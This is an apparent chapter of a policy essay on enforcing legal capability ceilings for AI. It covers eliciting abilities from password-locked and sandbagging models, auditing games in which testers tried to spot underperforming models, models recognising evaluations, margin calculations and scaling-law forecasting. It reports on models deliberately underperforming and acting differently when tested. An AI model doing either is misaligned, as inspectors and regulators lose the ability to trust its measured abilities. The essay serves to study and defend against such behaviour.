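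Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers, also failed in some cases. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, as long as the locked model sometimes produced a good answer. It did much worse in mathematics, where the model imitated such a weak student that it had too few successes to reward. A model that produced random text didn't improve at all.

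Greenblatt and colleagues used a fifth task to check whether the locks were unusually easy to undo. In it, very small models learned to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later, but this was still a small number.

These results are encouraging for inspectors, but they may be too optimistic, as Roger and Greenblatt explain in *Stress-testing capability elicitation by training*. The locked models had already practised giving good answers with the password. A model that held back for its own reasons might not have had that practice, and might also keep good performance on one task from spreading to others. Roger and Greenblatt add that a company determined to hide an ability could probably rig the fine-tuning too.

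### The UK auditing games

The AI Security Institute and its collaborators tested whether people could tell which models were holding back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the main round, in which one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test unless they received a password, and the other three did not hold back. A second team had to identify the models that were holding back.

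The second team first had 160 working hours, with access to the models' answers and internal activity but no permission to train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two that underperformed. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average.

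Training was much better at recovering ability than at identifying which models were underperforming. After training on one correct answer from the test in question, both underperforming models regained their full ability. But the other models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it.

Training can also add ability that wasn't there before. Oak, the second underperforming model, held back only on hacking challenges. Its password raised its score on them by 13 points, while training on a single example raised it by about 35. The larger gain overstates how much Oak was hiding, but it is more useful for setting a ceiling, because anyone with the weights could do the same training and get the ability, whether it was hidden or new.

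The inspector does need to train the model on the right test. Training on one subject unlocked another in the 2024 experiment, but when Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on other subjects, its hacking score didn't improve. So the inspector can't use a model's results in mathematics to rule out dangerous ability in hacking or biology.

The game was small, with one team of testers, so it can't provide reliable error rates. In an easier practice round, the testers caught one of the two underperforming models and cleared all the honest ones. The single training examples also came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, and testers may not have examples as good for open-ended work such as a research project. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that outside testers don't always have permission to train a model.

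Later results are mixed. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that some models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning, but training on examples quickly recovered their ability. Password-locked models remain a standard test bed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses them to test a method that intervenes inside the network.

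### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell when it is being tested, it can hold back only during tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this ability in the internal activity of six models. In every model, a simple classifier trained on that activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one random prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

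A model may recognise a test without acting differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two recent findings, that reasoning models' saying they are being tested has little effect on their behaviour, and that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested and acts on this, the results can be wrong in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. The second case would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

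Sometimes testers can't reach a conclusion. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. A company deciding whether to release a model can treat such a gap as one uncertainty among many. A ceiling needs a rule for these cases, and the safer rule is that a model stays illegal until its developer can show that it is below the limit.

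*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that behavioural tests can't put an upper bound on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates. Anyone who uses only such tests to argue that a model lacks an ability is assuming that it tried. Training the model on correct answers reduces the reliance on this assumption, because it changes the model instead of asking it to do its best. The auditing games suggest that this training works well on today's models, at least where testers have good answers to train on.

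### Sixteen points, then thirty-six

The elicitation gap can be large even when nobody suspects a model of holding back. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports that existing commercial models had a baseline score of 38.1% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, or 16 of 42 points. With software that made a model check and revise its proofs, the score rose to 85.7%, or 36 points. Each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5) solved five of the six problems with this software.

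Nobody retrained the models. A rule against AI at gold-medal level would have allowed a model based on its first score. Someone with a better way of using the model could then have reached gold-medal level with it, breaking the rule.

### How far below the ceiling a score must be

Regulators can allow for such gains by requiring a measured score well below the ceiling. Suppose the law bans any model that can score above 70% on a test of AI research, and better elicitation usually adds 15 points. Inspectors could then accept a measured score of at most 55%.

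But a margin that covers only the average gain fails about half the time. Suppose the gains average 15 points with a standard deviation of 5, and the test has 200 questions, so chance adds a standard error of about 3.5 points. The combined standard deviation is √(5² + 3.5²), or 6.1 points. To be 95% sure that a model stays below the ceiling, inspectors need to add another 1.645 × 6.1, or 10 points. The margin is then 25 points, and the highest acceptable score is 45%.

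Subtracting a fixed number of points works badly near the ends of the scale, since a model that scores 95% can't gain 15 points. It is better to use odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If c is the ceiling and better elicitation multiplies the odds by g, the highest acceptable score is

c / (c + g(1 − c))

At the Olympiad, the odds rose from 16/26 to 36/6, a factor of 9.75. The comparison is rough because examiners give partial credit for proofs. The table compares a fixed margin with margins based on a doubling of the odds and on a gain as large as the Olympiad's.

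| Ceiling | Score allowed if elicitation adds 15 points | If it doubles the odds | If it multiplies the odds by 9.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| 60% | 45% | 43% | 13% |
| 80% | 65% | 67% | 29% |
| 95% | 80% | 90% | 66% |

The right-hand column shows the drawback of caution. With a ceiling of 80%, a regulator who expected another gain like the Olympiad's would ban every model that scored above 29%, including many that would never get near that ceiling.

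### Replacing part of the guess with training

One objection is that these margins are guesses. The Olympiad result is one gain on one test, and the next improvement in elicitation may be larger or smaller. A developer could reasonably complain that its model was illegal because of an improvement nobody had made.

Inspectors can answer part of this objection by fine-tuning the model themselves. Suppose two models both score 40% on the test with the 70% ceiling. After training on a few good answers, the first scores 43% and the second 75%. The 25-point margin would have allowed both models, but the second is over the ceiling. The first is probably close to the highest score this method can bring out, so inspectors have a good case for using a smaller margin for it.

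Regulators could build this into the rules by requiring, for example, a 25-point margin when a developer only lets inspectors send prompts, and a 10-point margin on the score after training when it gives them full access. An honest developer would then have a reason to grant full access. Where the training took place would also matter. Roger's post warns that a developer trying to get around regulation could give auditors a misleading view of a model through the same online service that its own staff use.

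Some margin would still be necessary. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a small amount of fine-tuning doesn't measure what a model could do with new tools, better scaffolds or a very large further training run. Fine-tuning also works less well when testers have no good examples. The remaining margin would also be a guess, but it would cover a narrower range of possible improvements.

Inspectors should also publish how they got a score. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers report test results as lower bounds and state the test conditions. If testers report that they used ten attempts and no further training, anyone who later tries a hundred attempts knows that the score no longer applies.

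### How an approved model gets stronger

Methods for eliciting a model's abilities keep improving after inspectors have approved it. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have found hidden abilities in models "sometimes long after initial release". This matters more under a ceiling, because people would keep using the same models for years and would have strong reason to get more out of them.

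Better elicitation can therefore use up a model's margin below the ceiling even if its weights never change. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubles a model's odds of success each year. A model approved with a 29% success rate under an 80% ceiling would reach the ceiling in a little over three years, and one approved at 67% would reach it in one year.

Limits on training compute would hardly slow this down. MIRI's draft agreement allows up to 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model. Training a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the two that underperformed in the auditing game, ten times on one 2,000-token answer would take far less. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the total is 6 × 70 billion × 20,000, or about 8 × 10^15 operations, which one H100 running at full speed performs in under nine seconds. The draft's restrictions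 on research might slow the discovery of better methods, but its training limits would not stop people from using existing ones.

If a company runs a model on its own servers, a regulator can require a new test every year with the latest methods and withdraw approval if the score has risen too far. The company can also watch for users who get unexpectedly good results. Neither safeguard works once the company publishes the weights. OpenAI's framework therefore gives fine-tuning as an example of how to test a model before releasing its weights. A regulator should also require a larger margin for such a model, because the margin would have to last for as long as anyone kept a copy.

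## GPT-4 and after: predicting abilities before a training run

Inspectors can only test a model that already exists, however well they bring out its abilities, and by then it is too late to prevent a forbidden model from being created. A ceiling on ability therefore requires someone to estimate, before a large training run starts, what the finished model will be able to do and how wrong that estimate could be.

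### What OpenAI predicted in 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early public attempt to predict a model's abilities before training it. GPT-4 was too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI trained much smaller models with the same methods, fitted a curve to their results and extended it to GPT-4.

OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It based the prediction on small models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and it was highly accurate.

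OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the groups. Small models solve such problems so rarely that their success rate is difficult or impossible to estimate, so there is no trend to extrapolate. This is a serious problem for setting a ceiling, because the abilities a government wants to forbid are usually ones that small models don't have. OpenAI also gave no forecast for the bar exam, where GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor in the bottom 10%.

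Performance on another task, Hindsight Neglect, was hard to predict because the trend reversed. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the task shows a model several bets where the good ones won and the bad ones lost. The model then has to judge a bet that turned out the other way, such as a good bet that lost. GPT-4 did much better on this task, although larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4.

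OpenAI wrote that predicting abilities was important for safety and planned to register predictions before future large training runs. A licensing rule could require developers to register such predictions before they train a model.

### From loss to ability

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or compute. Loss measures how little probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI used the form

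L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the removable part of the loss shrinks as compute grows. If b is −0.15, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part by 10^−0.15, or about 0.71. Four such increases reduce it to about a quarter of its original size.

The loss alone doesn't tell an inspector whether a model can break into a network. MIRI points out that someone first has to connect the loss to a test score, and then the test score to ability in the real world. The first connection often has an S shape. Suppose a model's chance of success at some task is

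1 / (1 + e^(−4x))

where x is the distance from the midpoint in orders of magnitude of compute. The midpoint is the amount of compute at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Compute compared with the midpoint | x | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth | −3 | 1 in 160,000 |
| A hundredth | −2 | 1 in 3,000 |
| A tenth | −1 | 2% |
| Half | −0.3 | 23% |
| Equal | 0 | 50% |
| Double | 0.3 | 77% |
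| Ten times | 1 | 98% |

If a forecaster predicts a 50% success rate but misplaces the midpoint by a factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude), the actual result could be anywhere from 23% to 77%. The top rows show why OpenAI dropped the hardest problems. A pilot model with a thousandth of the compute would need about 160,000 attempts to succeed once. A developer can run a short programming problem that many times, but not a day-long cyberattack.

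A very small mistake in the scaling law can cause an error of this size, even though the loss prediction would still look excellent. Suppose the true value of b is −0.14 instead of −0.15. Over four orders of magnitude, the removable loss falls to 27.5% of its starting value instead of 25.1%. The finished model then performs only as well as the forecaster expected from a model with 0.27 orders of magnitude less compute, and its success rate is 26% instead of 50%. A mistake in the other direction would put the model well above the forecast.

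### How often the trend holds

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often a falling loss leads to predictable gains on tasks. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

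The trend also depended on details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, the scores of one research group's models improved steadily while those of another's rose and fell, although both groups had used some of the same training data. One difference between the experiments was the number of answer choices. On a reading test, which of two training data sets looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on computer code.

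The 39% figure is based on the methods of the time, and Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may raise it. Many of the tasks it covers are also ordinary ones that no regulator would care about. But an inspector can't assume that a new test of a dangerous ability will be among the predictable minority, and would first have to check the trend on earlier models.

Some predictions fail because of careless pilot runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and predicted the loss of one with 268 million. The accuracy of the prediction depended mainly on how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With four combinations they saw no scaling law, with 64 they saw an imprecise one, and with 256 it was accurate.

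Small models are harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations of settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tried four combinations at random would have a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. The smaller model would then often look worse than it should, so performance would seem to improve faster with size than it really does. A thorough search is practical at 4 million parameters because a model that size trains in under an hour on one chip. The researchers still warn that small errors compound when anyone extends the curve, and their own test model was only eight times as large as the largest model they fitted.

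### Whether sudden jumps are real

If an ability appears without warning, even carefully tuned pilot runs can't reveal it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. According to the paper, nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many jumps come from how researchers score the models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while other metrics show smooth progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how this happens. Suppose the pass mark in an exam is 50, and four successive models score 44, 48, 52 and 56. Their marks rise steadily, but a table showing only passes and failures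 suggests that the first two models have no ability and the last two have full ability.

Later work found jumps that a change of metric did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice exams. It replaced right-or-wrong marking with two continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found sharp jumps on a continuous measure. The jumps came at random, so two models of the same size that differed only in their random starting numbers could gain an ability at different points.

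The 2026 paper describes one hypothesis for why the loss falls smoothly even if abilities jump. Under this hypothesis, a model learns a great many small skills, each abruptly. The loss averages over all of them, so the individual jumps disappear, much as a country's population grows smoothly although each birth is a sudden event.

Both sides are probably right about some tasks, and the dispute matters more for deciding what to measure than for deciding what is dangerous. An attack on a power grid either works or doesn't, so a jump in the success rate is a real jump in danger even if every underlying skill improved gradually. GPT-6 Astra's sudden success against the UK's hardest cyber range may be an example. But where a smooth measure exists, inspectors can see the jump coming. As well as whether an attack succeeds, they could record how many steps the model completes or the probability it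 gives to the right next step. If the jump appears on every measure and comes at a random point, a forecaster can justify only a wide range.

### Abilities gained through reinforcement learning

OpenAI's 2023 predictions mostly concerned pre-training. Much of a current model's skill at reasoning and acting comes from reinforcement learning, where forecasting methods are newer and can't extrapolate as far.

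Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 hours of chip time looking for a curve that would predict its results. They settled on

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the plateau the model would eventually reach, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. Fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run on mathematics problems, the curve correctly predicted the result at 100,000 hours. Across three identical runs, the estimated plateau varied by about two percentage points.

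The invented S-shaped curve for the 50% forecast uses the same formula, with a start of zero, a plateau of 100% and a steepness B of 1.74. Khatri and colleagues measured B at 1.77 and 2.01 for two versions of their method, so real reinforcement learning curves can be at least as steep.

They predicted successfully across only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI had predicted across a factor of a thousand or more. They also measured success mainly on problems from the same collection as the training problems, where performance is easier to predict than on something new. The plateau also depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in a single part of the calculation raised the plateau from 52% to 61%.

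*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested forecasts on other kinds of tasks, again across nearly a doubling. They held up well in mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. The study also compared the S-shaped curve with a line that rises by a constant amount for each tenfold increase in compute. The two were often almost identical over the range used for fitting and diverged only beyond it. One model followed the rising line more closely, while the other levelled off. With only the early data, a developer could have defended either forecast, and a regulator could not have told which was right.

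Researchers can partly predict a model's later abilities from its pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. A model's loss after pre-training predicted how well it would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pre-training also improved faster. A language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. But the researchers could not use short runs to predict where performance would level off.

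Before reinforcement learning starts, inspectors could also run a test that needs little compute. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) gave partly trained models several attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models that scored higher generally also did better after reinforcement learning. The test could miss some abilities, though. Shen and colleagues found that on hard chess puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before.

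No single formula is likely to cover every ability. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested its fitted laws at 10 to 100 times the compute used to fit them and found their predictions accurate. But in Craftax, a survival game, the best achievable results did not follow one simple law throughout training. The study argues that not every environment in which a model might learn has a scaling law. An inspector would therefore have to establish the trend separately for hacking, biology and AI research.

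### Forecasting the whole field

All of these methods predict what one developer will get from a training recipe that it has already tried at a smaller scale. Governments also need to know what anyone might build in two or three years, because that determines where to set a compute limit and how often to lower it. This is harder to predict, since somebody may find a better recipe. MIRI thinks solid forecasts for the field might become possible during a halt, if restrictions on research had stopped algorithms and data from improving.

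Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting the best models' scores. They used a two-step method that predicts how often people will prefer a future model's answers to other models' answers, based on its release date, and then predicts test scores from that preference rating. Starting from the release date worked better than starting from training compute in both of their two-step methods, probably because the date also reflects better algorithms.

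In early 2025 they forecast scores for January 2026 on three tests of AI agents. They made a low forecast for models in a simple scaffold and, where they had the data, a high one for models in the best public scaffolds. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

| Test | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Result |
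|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 matches experts) | 0.73 | | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Progress in software was a little slower than the high forecast, while progress in hacking exceeded every forecast by at least 16 points. Pimpale and colleagues had expected AI to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026. It did so about a year earlier, although that result covers only five of the seven tasks. The outcome fell within their 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033, but an interval of nearly eight years would be little use to an official deciding when to tighten a ceiling.

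The gap between the low and high forecasts shows how elicitation affects predictions as well as tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified in the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. A forecast based on the lower score would predict how future models perform when poorly elicited.

The survey also covered dangerous-capability thresholds. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did so. Many of the forecasters had explained that they didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. That reasoning was mistaken, although one event can't show that the 30% estimate was wrong.

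Forecasts over longer periods have had larger errors. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI, reviews his own and other people's forecasts. In August 2025 he estimated that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September of that year. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and models had reached 53% a year before that. He had been more optimistic about progress than most of the experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answered the same questions.

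Forecasts from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers were far worse. The median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, but OpenAI published its model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after the survey. Forecasts of time horizons also underestimated progress. By March 2026, Cotra found that her January forecast was already much too low.

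Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on an S-shaped curve it takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

A forecast can also miss by 62 points with less unexpected progress than one might think. On the invented curve with its slope of 4, going from 32% to 94% takes about 7.5 times as much compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, as in the estimates used for MIRI's limit, the field makes that much progress in about nine months. FrontierMath's real curve may be less steep, but a regulator who used a test score to plan two years ahead could easily be wrong by this much.

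### What a licence could require

A government can require a forecast of the model's abilities for each large training run, though it can't rely on forecasts of the field's overall progress to keep every model below a ceiling. The rule might require pilot runs, a stated range of error, and tests during training.

The pilot runs would use the same methods and data as the planned run, at several smaller sizes. Suppose a developer tries 256 combinations of settings with a hundred-thousandth of the planned compute, 64 with a ten-thousandth and 16 with a thousandth. Together these pilots would use about 2.5% as much compute as the planned run, which is practical. Because some abilities appear at random points, the developer should also repeat the best pilots from different random starts.

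For a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, the largest of these pilots would use only 10^21, which is below the level at which the draft requires approval. Inspectors would still need access to the pilots, because a developer that wanted a low forecast could tune its smallest pilots well and its largest ones badly, making progress with size look slower than it was. An inspector could catch this by trying random combinations of settings on the large pilots. If 28.1% of combinations are close to the best, as they were for the 134-million-parameter models of Lourie and colleagues, trying eight would give a 93% chance of finding a good one.

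The developer would then state a range for each dangerous ability before training began, and the top of the range would have to be below the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is a 60% success rate on a test that follows the invented curve, and the errors in the developer's past forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude. To be 95% sure of staying below the ceiling, the developer would have to aim for a success rate of at most 17%. If the standard deviation were only 0.1, it could aim for 44%, so an honest developer would benefit from forecasting well.

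Regulators would also have to track how often each developer's predictions were right. If a developer gave ten 90% ranges and three or more results fell outside them, the regulator could reasonably demand wider ranges for the next run, since that many misses would happen by chance only about 7% of the time.

Tests during training would limit the damage from a bad forecast. The steeper the curve, the closer together the tests need to be. If inspectors tested the model each time its total compute doubled, its success rate could go from 50% at one test to 77% at the next, well past a ceiling of 60%. If they tested after every 25% increase, the rate would rise by at most about ten points between tests, but this would require roughly ten tests during the last tenfold increase in compute. A developer could still train a model that exceeded the ceiling, but it would be only slightly over and still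 inside a monitored data centre, where inspectors could watch the developer delete it.

To account for the post-training a half-trained model still lacks, the developer could give a copy a short period of reinforcement learning at each test, or inspectors could count a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of many attempts. For the main period of reinforcement learning, a regulator could approve one doubling of compute at a time, because current forecasts have proved reliable only about that far ahead. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 hours of chip time would take five approvals.

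Such a rule is weakest when a developer uses a new method, because pilots of the old method give little help in predicting the new one's results. Pimpale and colleagues had this problem with o1, because their forecasts did not account for its long reasoning. A regulator could require the developer to repeat the pilots with the new method and start with a much smaller run, but not to give an accurate range for a method that nobody had tried at more than one size.
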